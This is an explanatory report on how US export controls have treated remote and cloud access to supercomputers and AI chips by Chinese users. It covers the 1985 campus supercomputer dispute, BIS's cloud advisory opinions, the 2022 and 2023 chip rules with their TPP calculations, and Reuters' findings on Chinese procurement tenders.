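# Chinese Access to US Supercomputing Through Remote Use and Academic Collaboration

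## What remote access to a supercomputer is, and what export controls regulate

Remote access to a supercomputer means using its computing power over a network without receiving the machine. A researcher in Shanghai can run a calculation on hardware in Illinois or Malaysia, with only data passing between the two places. United States export controls developed around items that are physically moved, such as machine tools, chips, blueprints, and disks of software. Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Over the same period, Chinese companies have rented time on such chips in other countries, and a dispute has grown over who may use academic supercomputers inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, issued a rule on remote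 access in November 2026.

### The machine and its user

A supercomputer is a large number of computers working on one problem. The computers are servers, which are boxes of processors and memory, and a fast internal network links hundreds or thousands of them so that they can share a calculation too big for any one. Engineers call a group of linked servers a cluster. There is no agreed size at which a cluster becomes a supercomputer, but BIS's October 2022 chip rule, as quoted by the accounting firm KPMG, legally defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is about the volume of a room 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. Many university machines commonly called supercomputers are well below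 that threshold.

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The best known is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that went on sale in 2022 and is usually installed eight to a server.

To use an academic supercomputer remotely, a user gets an account and logs in from an ordinary computer. The user copies a program and its data to the supercomputer's storage, then submits a job, which is a short file stating which program to run, on how many processors and for how long. Scheduling software queues the job and starts it when enough processors are free. The results are saved to a file, which the user downloads. Commercial cloud customers usually don't have to queue. They rent servers, by the hour or for years at a time, and install whatever software they like. This arrangement is called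 infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

BIS did not define "remote access" in its November 2026 rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the usual meaning as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it. Under this definition, the provider hands over none of the underlying hardware, software or technology, and most of the legal argument depends on that condition.

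### Why the computing matters to governments

Weapons designers were among the first customers for supercomputers. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories relied on simulations to predict how aging warheads would behave, and they bought some of the world's largest computers to run them. These simulations need high-precision numbers, which is why the legal definition of a supercomputer starts from 64-bit arithmetic.

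AI training is the newer concern. To train a model, a developer runs data through it over and over, adjusting billions of internal values, often on thousands of chips for weeks. What comes out is a file. The developer can copy it anywhere and run it on other hardware, so a rental that ends after three months can leave a lasting capability behind. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, gives as its reason that advanced models could support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use.)

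How useful rented computing is to a military depends on the task. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require chips that the user physically holds. But Tan considers the cloud more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and analyzing intelligence. A ban on shipping chips therefore most restricts the military uses closest to the battlefield, while anyone who can rent computing can still do the development work that comes before them.

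Governments also worry about civilian users. When BIS imposed the chip controls of October 2022, it pointed to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the Chinese state draws on civilian research and industry to modernize its armed forces. On that view, a civilian laboratory's results may later reach the military, whatever the laboratory intended. This is an argument about risk, and it also applies to much harmless research.

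### How the regulations work

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and draws most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Whether an exporter needs a license under the EAR depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The EAR apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Part 772*, the regulations' glossary, defines a commodity as "any article, material, or supply except technology and software". Under *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, the EAR cover everything inside the United States, American-made items wherever they are, and foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content (25 percent for most destinations). The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment.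 This rule matters here because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the H100. Without it, an H100 shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia might never come under American law.

An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license. Both a supercomputer in Illinois and an office chair in the same room are subject to the EAR. License requirements depend largely on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a numbered entry; advanced AI chips are under 3A090. Computing time has no entry because it is not a commodity, software, or technology, and BIS for years advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

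**Destination.** The EAR sort countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 consists of those under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. An H100 bound for Shanghai needs a license because of its destination, while one bound for Tokyo needs a license only if something about the recipient or the use requires it.

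**End user.** Two tests matter most for Chinese users. The first is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exporters may not send items under the EAR without a license, including many items that could otherwise go to the same country without one. The second is the ultimate-parent test, which covers any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and any company whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered there. For example, selling H100s to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary for an office in Tokyo requires a license because the ultimate parent is in Beijing, even though neither Singapore nor Japan is in D:5.

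**End use.** Some requirements depend on what the recipient will do with the item. Since October 2022, for example, BIS has controlled items for use in a supercomputer "located in or destined to" China. This control depends on where the machine is, not where its users are, so it doesn't cover a supercomputer in Texas even if all its users log in from Beijing.

If a license is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. License exceptions in the regulations allow particular shipments without an application.

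These controls apply only to events that the EAR treat as an export or its equivalent. If a company ships a server from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer then sends it to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian owner sells it to someone else in Malaysia, that is a transfer (in-country), which Part 734 defines as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. Because the definition includes end use, BIS can regulate machines that have already arrived. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats an operator's switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorization, even if the server doesn't move.

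A deemed export takes place when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. The EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing is shipped. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows a Chinese colleague there controlled design files for a chip may need the same license as for sending the files to China. The rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders or people with protected status, such as refugees, according to *Deemed exports*, the University of Nevada, Reno's guide for its researchers.

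Under this definition, a release has to reveal technology or source code, and running a job on an H100 reveals nothing about how to make one. Compiled programs, or object code, are outside the deemed-export rule, and published information and the results of fundamental research are outside the EAR altogether. A university may well have a licensing problem if it puts controlled source code in a directory that a foreign collaborator can read, but the collaborator's use of processor time does not add to that problem.

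### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C). The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so twice the MacTOPS generally matches the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on.

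In the version that Nvidia builds into eight-chip servers, the H100 has a peak of 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The chip runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but each operation counts for twice as much, so the result is practically the same. The bit-length term is there to keep a chip from gaining an advantage in the count by working on shorter numbers. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but BIS excludes it from the calculation.

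Entry 3A090 covers data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A second test, based on both TPP and chip area, covers smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

BIS calculates the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up their individual TPPs. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000, which works out to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing the news site TechCrunch. Because TPP is a rate, it doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A thousand H100s have the same aggregate TPP whether they are rented for a day or a year, although a year's rental could train a far larger model.

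### Three routes to American computing

A user in China can reach American computing power in three main ways. One involves ACCESS, a National Science Foundation program that gives researchers time on academic supercomputers. The foundation is a US government agency that funds research.

| Route | Who owns the hardware | Who approves the user | Does a chip cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic supercomputer in the United States | A university or research center, often with federal money | ACCESS approves a project's allocation of time; the principal investigator can then add collaborators | No |
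| Commercial cloud in the United States | A cloud company | The cloud company, under its own customer checks | No |
| Data center in a third country | A data center operator or cloud company, which may be local, American or Chinese | The operator or cloud company; BIS may also have to license the chips | Yes, into the host country, but not into China |

What BIS can do depends largely on the last column. A chip on its way to Malaysia is an export or a reexport, and if the shipment needs a license, BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had the power to restrict foreign data centers through such conditions but had not historically used it. BIS has much less power over a chip that an American cloud company buys for a data center in Virginia, because the sale takes place inside the United States and is not an export. Tan notes that this holds even when the American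 buyer has a foreign parent. The same reasoning applies to a university's purchase of a supercomputer.

Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent computing power in third countries. He thinks they probably use clouds inside the United States as well, but finds much less information about this. He explains the difference by saying that Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on American soil. That is an inference about motive, and public information would be about as scarce if the companies were renting in the United States and nobody had reported it.

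## How computing services came to fall outside export control, to 2022

BIS advised in 2009 that computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The government had faced the same problem of foreign access about 25 years earlier, when Soviet-bloc scientists were using Cray supercomputers on university campuses.

### The campus supercomputers of 1985

In early 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) put up $200 million for supercomputer centers at four universities. A supercomputer then meant any machine that did more than 100 million calculations a second, a billionth of the threshold BIS would set in 2022. The draft contracts barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries from the new machines, and the universities refused to sign. *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, published in Physics Today that September, reports that the foundation then asked each center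 only to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the consortium running the center near Princeton accepted this, though the consortium kept the option of withdrawing. Illinois and Cornell objected even to the weaker clause, and the foundation dropped it for them.

An interagency group was still drafting that national policy in secret. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), since declassified, consists of the group's minutes and options paper. The United States already refused to sell supercomputers to countries proscribed by COCOM, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their export controls. It had also persuaded Japan, the only other manufacturer, to require foreign buyers to keep nationals of those countries, including China, off the machines. Japan enforced the same rule at home and had turned down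 three dozen visa applications because of it. The United States had no domestic rule, although 65 of the 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department were in the country.

The options paper lists three goals for the controls: keep the machines out of proscribed countries, keep production technology from those countries' nationals, and stop those nationals from using Western supercomputers for military or intelligence work that a lesser machine couldn't do. An export ban achieves the first goal, but the last requires control over use, and a machine that stayed in Illinois needed no export license to which officials could attach conditions. The group therefore considered controls through visas and the computer centers. Officials could refuse or restrict visas for everyone from the proscribed countries, perhaps with case-by-case exceptions, or allow basic science if the centers'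 managers screened and monitored the programs. At their meeting on August 12, 1985, the agencies chose "no access" as their opening position for talks with the universities.

Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official who pressed hardest for the ban, told the New York Times that it made no sense to let foreigners use militarily sensitive machines that the United States would not export to their countries (Sanger 1985, *Curb on Campus Computers*). Pentagon officials worried less that visitors would steal the technology than that they would use it for problems in aerodynamics, nuclear weapons and code-breaking. According to the options paper, scientists from proscribed countries had already spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers.

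The universities objected partly on principle. A Cornell official told Sanger that the university would not let anyone dictate who its students could be or which facilities they could use. The Council of the American Physical Society called the proposed limits an unprecedented intrusion into academic freedom, since the centers did no classified work. *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, which printed the statement in Physics Today in December 1985, also reports the practical case against a ban. John Connolly, who ran the foundation's supercomputing office, checked the names of 700 principal investigators against the proposed policy and found two people it might exclude, both Czech. His check covered only the heads of projects, not the students and colleagues who worked under them.

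Erich Bloch, the foundation's director, proposed security procedures to the government instead of a nationality rule. Users would need passwords, the centers would log each user's time to the millisecond, and intelligence agencies could see the user lists. Bloch thought break-ins were a minor threat and misuse by authorized users was more serious. He expected peer review to keep out most unsuitable projects, and colleagues to notice anyone who used more computing time than their results justified.

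Neither side had a good way to handle commercial machines. According to the options paper, the owners of two private supercomputers leased time to any customer. An NSF lawyer told Physics Today that foreign scientists could probably buy time from companies such as Boeing, and called this a loophole that any policy would have to close. Chinese researchers were another difficulty, because the Reagan administration was relaxing its policy toward China. Connolly wanted exceptions for them, but Bryen doubted that the government could administer any.

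Accounts of the outcome differ. In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Big Brother Wins Another*, an editorial against the limits, said the government had "apparently won" its restrictions on Soviet-bloc scholars. In 1988 The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off* reported that the foundation had sent the administration draft guidelines that would allow foreign scientists to use American supercomputers, so the matter was either still open or had been reopened. Whatever the administration finally did about the campuses, export law acquired no general rule that using a computer counts as exporting it.

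### The cloud opinions, 2009 to 2014

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to one party's question, and it applies only to the facts that party described. In October 2008, a company whose name BIS withheld asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, in which a customer's program runs on a loosely connected group of computers that may be far apart. The company said that its customers stored data or ran predetermined programs, that the software they had to download was generally open source, and that it could not see which applications they ran.

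The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on January 13. On the main question, it concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the regulations cover three kinds of item and the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the user controlled software, that would be an export. Manuals, instructions or consulting that taught the user how to work the system would be technology subject to the EAR, unless they were publicly available.

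A separate section of the regulations, 744.6, forbids Americans to perform services that they know will directly assist certain weapons programs, even if they export nothing. BIS said that this section applied to cloud computing. The passage it quoted covered missile work in a listed group of countries and chemical and biological weapons anywhere. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so the restriction could apply to a provider that lacked proof. But BIS also told the company that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. A provider that could not see its customers' programs and did not have to ask their nationality would seldom know enough for the restriction to apply.

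The company also asked whether it became an exporter when customers took their results abroad. BIS said no, because the user, who gains most from the transfer, is the principal party in interest. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) concluded that the opinions made the user responsible for compliance. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, and BIS accepted that a foreign user could not be one. When the user was foreign, nobody in the transaction met the definition unless the provider was acting as the user's agent.

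BIS's answer on License Exception APP shows that it had regulated remote access before. The exception let companies ship certain computers abroad without applying for a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, "either physically or computationally". Like the 1980s agreement with Japan, it attached a restriction on users to exported hardware. BIS said that the condition still bound a cloud company that had received such computers, but did not apply where a service drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which one a given customer was using. BIS made that concession for practical reasons and did not suggest that it lacked the power to impose the condition.

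On January 11, 2011, BIS issued its next opinion, which its index of *Advisory Opinions* lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". BIS said that a cloud company needs no deemed-export license for foreign systems administrators who maintain its network in the United States, even if they can open controlled technical data that customers store on its servers. It reasoned that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the 2009 opinion's logic somewhat at odds with ordinary export principles and judged that the new opinion had produced "no clear victor" either.

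In 2014 a company asked BIS about online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it, an arrangement now known as software as a service. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the earlier reasoning from processors to programs. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country, although BIS warned that technology might. The company had also asked about certain encryption programs that many foreign governments needed a license to receive. BIS said that those governments could use the programs on an American server without a license.

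In 2016 BIS added a rule on cloud storage to the regulations themselves. A company that stores unclassified technology or source code on a foreign server does not export it if the data is encrypted end to end to a set standard and the company does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country such as China. An export occurs if the company later gives a foreign person the password, key or other means of reading the data. The rule covers information that the cloud customer owns, not the sale of computing time.

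Latham & Watkins stress that the three opinions were specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete code for cloud computing, but the industry relied on them anyway. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says that cloud companies have built their compliance operations for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. The opinions interpret the regulations as they stood before Congress passed ECRA, the main statute behind BIS's powers, in 2018. They do not settle whether BIS could write new regulations to cover computing services, which lawyers would dispute when the November 2026 rule appeared.

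### Listed supercomputing centers

While cloud companies were adopting this position, BIS was tightening restrictions on hardware sales to Chinese supercomputing bodies. In February 2015 it added four of them to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology, which is run by the Chinese military, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said that the university had used American processors and circuit boards to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that these were believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel processors, was the fastest computer in the world at the time. The Commerce Department also refused Intel a license to ship more processors for Chinese supercomputer projects.

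China kept building supercomputers, and in June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new machine at the national center in Wuxi with processors designed in China, took first place in the world rankings. In June 2019 BIS extended its listings to the supercomputer maker Sugon, which it said had publicly acknowledged military users, along with three chip companies linked to Sugon and a military-owned computing institute in Wuxi. In April 2021 it added the national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and three chip designers, for building supercomputers used by China's military or its weapons programs.

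For these bodies, the license requirement covered every item subject to the EAR, down to a single ordinary processor, but it covered only items. After February 2015, the center in Guangzhou needed a license to buy one Intel chip but, by the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, could run a job on ten thousand such chips in Virginia without one. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the same mismatch for later AI chips, with end users who are barred from receiving the hardware using equivalent computing power remotely while the companies involved comply with the rules.

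The Entity List did not plainly forbid renting computing power to a listed customer, but a cloud company that did so would still have run some legal risk. Any program or manual it sent the customer would have needed a license unless it was publicly available, because the listing covered even software and technology that other Chinese customers could receive freely. From March 2021, Section 744.6 also covered nuclear explosive devices and support for Chinese military intelligence. A careful provider therefore had reason to turn such a customer away. None of this is evidence that a listed center rented American processors in these years.

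### Ordinary cloud services and controlled computing

The reasoning suits ordinary cloud services well. A firm in São Paulo that keeps its payroll on a server in Virginia does not receive the server or learn how to build one, and the provider can close the account at any time. If each login were an export, the provider would have to classify its equipment and screen its users before a foreign customer could open a spreadsheet. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the software-as-a-service industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a potential export.

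It suits supercomputers much less well, because governments control them for the calculations they can do, and a calculation gives the same answer whoever owns the machine. Renting out a supercomputer is compatible with the 1985 options paper's goals of keeping the hardware and the production technology away from a rival, but it defeats the goal of preventing military use. The 2009 test depends on whether the provider has sent an item, so the result is the same for a payroll as for a warhead simulation. Section 744.6 can treat the two differently, but only when the provider knows which one it is running.

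The first BIS opinion probably did little harm when it was written. A loosely connected grid lacks the fast internal network that a weapons simulation needs. American academics had also argued in 1985 that Soviet scientists were unlikely to reveal secret military work by running it on an American machine. That argument is still strong for nuclear weapons codes, but it is weaker for AI because a developer can train a general-purpose model on ordinary text and put it to military use later.

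The cloud also lacked the safeguards that Bloch offered in 1985. He relied on scarce computer time, expert review of each project and colleagues who would notice misuse. A commercial customer, however, needs only to pay, and the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 could not see what its customers were running. By October 2022, when BIS began to restrict the sale of AI chips to China, cloud companies were renting out large, tightly linked clusters of those chips, and the 2009 advice still applied to the rentals.

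## Chip controls and cloud rental, 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that BIS justified the rule by saying that such hardware improves data processing and analysis, including through AI, and that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses. An exascale machine does a billion billion calculations a second, ten times the minimum speed in BIS's legal definition of a supercomputer.

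### The October 2022 rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) combined a control on chips with a control on supercomputers. The new entry 3A090 covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, since training a large model requires both. The A100 and its successor, the H100, met these tests.

The supercomputer control applied to any item under the EAR that an exporter knew would help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China, including items that otherwise needed no license. One commenter objected that even a standard laptop might need a license if somebody used it with a supercomputer. BIS answered this and other comments a year later, in the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept its definition of a supercomputer and explained that it meant thousands of processor cores in one place,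 joined by a high-speed network. The definition excluded computers linked over the internet across long distances, such as the kind of grid that BIS had considered in 2009.

For chip factories, BIS restricted people as well as goods. An American needed a license to service equipment at an advanced Chinese chip plant even if the equipment itself was outside the EAR. Another commenter pointed out that BIS wrote no equivalent rule for supercomputing. The commenter warned that Chinese users could move their calculations to rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and that American allies might sell them the computing time. The commenter asked BIS to clarify what it intended, given its opinions of 2009 and 2011.

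BIS replied that it was also concerned that China might use IaaS to undermine the controls and that it was still considering a regulatory response, but it did not withdraw the opinions.

### What BIS added in October 2023

By then Nvidia had designed around the first rule. Its A800 and H800 chips, made for the Chinese market, exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100 but were about as fast at the arithmetic used in AI training. BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as controlled ones, so it dropped its connection-speed test and adopted total processing performance (TPP) as its main measure.

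The rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the threshold, into an equally powerful cluster. The rule set the TPP thresholds of 4,800 and 1,600, and a data center chip between the two needed a license if its performance density was at least 5.92. Exporters of some weaker chips to China only had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to object.

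The 2022 rule required chip licenses for China, and BIS soon added Macau. To stop chips from reaching China through other countries, the 2023 rule extended the requirement to a much longer list, 43 countries by the count in *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), an article on the legal site Mondaq. The list included the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam but not Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia. BIS said it would normally approve sales to the listed countries unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

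For the rest of the world, BIS relied on the ultimate-parent test. Under Section 744.23 of the regulations, an exporter now needed a license if it knew that advanced chips were for a company covered by the test. BIS cited credible press reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad where they or other Chinese companies could keep training AI models.

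### Chips "for an entity" headquartered in China

Under the new control, a Chinese cloud company could not receive H100s at its data center in Malaysia without a license, whoever its customers were. BIS gave this as its example of what the control was meant to cover.

Suppose instead that a Malaysian company buys a thousand H100s, puts them in its own building and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. BIS described the restricted transactions as exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and "for" is ambiguous. If it refers to the company that gets the hardware, the chips are for the Malaysian operator and need no license. If it refers to the company that benefits from them, they may be for the Chinese developer, especially if the operator bought them to fill the developer's order.

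The regulations define an end user as someone who both receives an item and ultimately uses it, which leaves unclear whether a Chinese developer that uses the chips but never receives them qualifies. The exporter must also know about the Chinese company when the chips are shipped or transferred. If an operator buys chips before looking for customers, its supplier knows much less about who will use them.

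BIS's aim of stopping Chinese companies from training models abroad supports the broader meaning, because a Chinese developer can train the same model whether it rents hardware from a Chinese company or a Malaysian one. But in the same document, BIS asked the public what further regulation to adopt for customers who develop large AI models on rented hardware. It would have had less need to ask if the new control already covered them. BIS also asked how a provider could tell that a customer was developing such a model, and whether companies could find out where a customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

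Lawyers at the time considered the question open or read the rule narrowly. Covington told clients in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that BIS had not restricted cloud infrastructure providers but was seeking comments on doing so. Baker McKenzie (2023) listed cloud access among the topics that BIS had not fully addressed. Looking back in 2026, WilmerHale called the treatment of third-country data centers "less settled" than that of direct exports. BIS did not set out its reading of Section 744.23 until the November 2026 rule, which says the section applies when a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

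For a cloud company's data center in Virginia, the meaning of "for" hardly mattered, since nobody had exported the chips.

BIS asked about two other possible changes that would have affected rented computing. The first would have exempted from the controls chips that worked together at full speed in groups of up to, say, 256 but could exchange data outside the group only very slowly. Anyone renting such chips could train small models but not the largest ones. The second concerned the definition of a supercomputer, which BIS feared might increasingly cover ordinary commercial data centers. By Nvidia's published figures, about 1,500 H100s reach the definition's 64-bit threshold.

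### Rentals in the Chinese procurement records

The press reported on Chinese companies renting restricted chips well before anyone examined the procurement records. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was renting access to A100s. In June 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips in the United States from the cloud company Oracle. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They describe different things, because a company in China could rent A100s that a Chinese operator had lawfully imported before October 2022, without using a foreign data center.

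*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* (Reuters, August 2024) draws on more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted on public databases, mostly over the previous year. Chinese state bodies publish notices of what they intend to buy and, often, of who won the contract. Tender notices are therefore evidence of an intention to buy, and award notices of a contract, but neither kind establishes what the buyer went on to run.

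Reuters found at least 11 institutions that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. The table draws on Reuters' companion article, *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* (2024). AWS (Amazon Web Services) is Amazon's cloud business, and Azure is Microsoft's. A thousand yuan was worth about $140.

| Institution | What it sought | Price (yuan) | US cloud named | Outcome |
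|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Servers with A100 and H100 chips | 200,000 | AWS | Bought through Yunda Technology |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | AWS | Bought through Xiamen Hanwei; AWS denies that restricted chips were involved |
| Zhejiang Lab | Cloud computing for its language model, GeoGPT | 184,000 | AWS | The lab says that it did not go ahead |
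| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA (chip-design software) | Overseas account for using the AI model Claude 3 | 600,000 | AWS | The center reported the purchase in its tender document |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens (units of text) for OpenAI's models | Not given | Azure | Supplied by Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Accounts for OpenAI's models | Not given | Azure | Unknown |
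| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | None | Hefei Advanced Computing Center filled the order |
| Tsinghua University | At least ten servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | None | Beijing Parallel Technology won the contract |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | None | Bought from Shenzhen Yunbing |
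| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with access to A100s | Not given | None | Inner Mongolia Tongfang won the contract |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not given | None | Unknown |

Seven of the 11 institutions asked for A100s or H100s, but only Shenzhen University and the Fujian college named an American cloud as the source. AWS told Reuters that most of the college's "small tender" was for skills training and that the cloud services in it used no restricted chips. Shenzhen University is therefore the only case where the records show a purchase of access to restricted chips from a named American cloud and the provider did not specifically deny it. The university spent about $28,000 on an unspecified project, and neither it nor Yunda answered questions.

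The other five chip tenders do not show where the machines were. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind USTC's 500 servers, and the Chinese suppliers may have been renting out A100s that were already in China. If so, these contracts are evidence of demand for Nvidia chips, and perhaps of smuggling or of purchases made before the controls, but not of remote access to computers abroad.

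Most of the purchases were small. SUSTech paid about 8.4 yuan, or $1.20, for an hour's use of one A100. At that rate, Shenzhen University could have rented a single eight-chip server for about four months, and Tsinghua could have rented 80 chips for about a month. The Fujian college's 85,000 yuan would have paid for 4,000 chips for only two and a half hours, so the size of the cluster it could access is a poor measure of how much computing it could afford. SUSTech bought a little over 1 percent of the roughly 1.7 million A100-hours that Meta reported using to train the largest of its Llama 2 models in 2023.

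The 4,000 A100s in USTC's order could do 1.7 million chip-hours of work in 18 days, and their aggregate TPP of almost 20 million exceeds the threshold that BIS set in 2026. BIS added the university to the Entity List in May 2024, for acquiring American quantum-computing technology that could help the Chinese military and for involvement in China's nuclear program. The order came before the listing, since the tender dates from March and the procurement notice from April.

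All four institutions that named AWS dealt with Chinese intermediaries rather than directly with Amazon. Such an intermediary opens or supplies the account and passes on the service, so the cloud company may know the intermediary better than the institution using its machines. Amazon also sought Chinese business itself. Two former executives told Reuters that it had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients in China and abroad. The head of AWS in Greater China promoted Claude 3 at a conference in Shanghai in May 2024.

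Three of the tenders concerned AI models rather than chips, and the developers' terms for these models were stricter than the export rules. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, though a Chinese company's subsidiary could use it from a supported country. OpenAI said that it did not support its services in China and that Microsoft's policies governed the Azure version. Microsoft did not comment. After Reuters contacted Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China cloud regions, and it deleted several promotional posts without giving a reason.

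AWS said that it complied with all applicable American law, and Reuters reported that providing chips through the cloud did not violate the rules. But a Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that the department wanted resources to strengthen "existing controls that restrict PRC companies from accessing advanced AI chips through remote access". This wording suggests that some controls already existed, which is consistent with the 2023 restriction on Chinese cloud companies abroad.

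### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024, grew out of a concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from. In response, President Trump ordered the department on January 19, 2021, to propose identity checks for users of American infrastructure as a service (IaaS). BIS asked the public for ideas that September. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models.

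The 2021 order rests on the president's emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, so the 2009 opinion was not an obstacle, and BIS did not have to argue that renting out a computer was an export. BIS placed the proposal in a part of the Commerce Department's regulations separate from the EAR.

The proposal would have applied to American companies that supply processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. These companies and their foreign resellers would each have needed a customer identification program, BIS's term for a set procedure for verifying and recording customers' identities. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) describes this requirement and the reports on AI training as the proposal's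 main elements.

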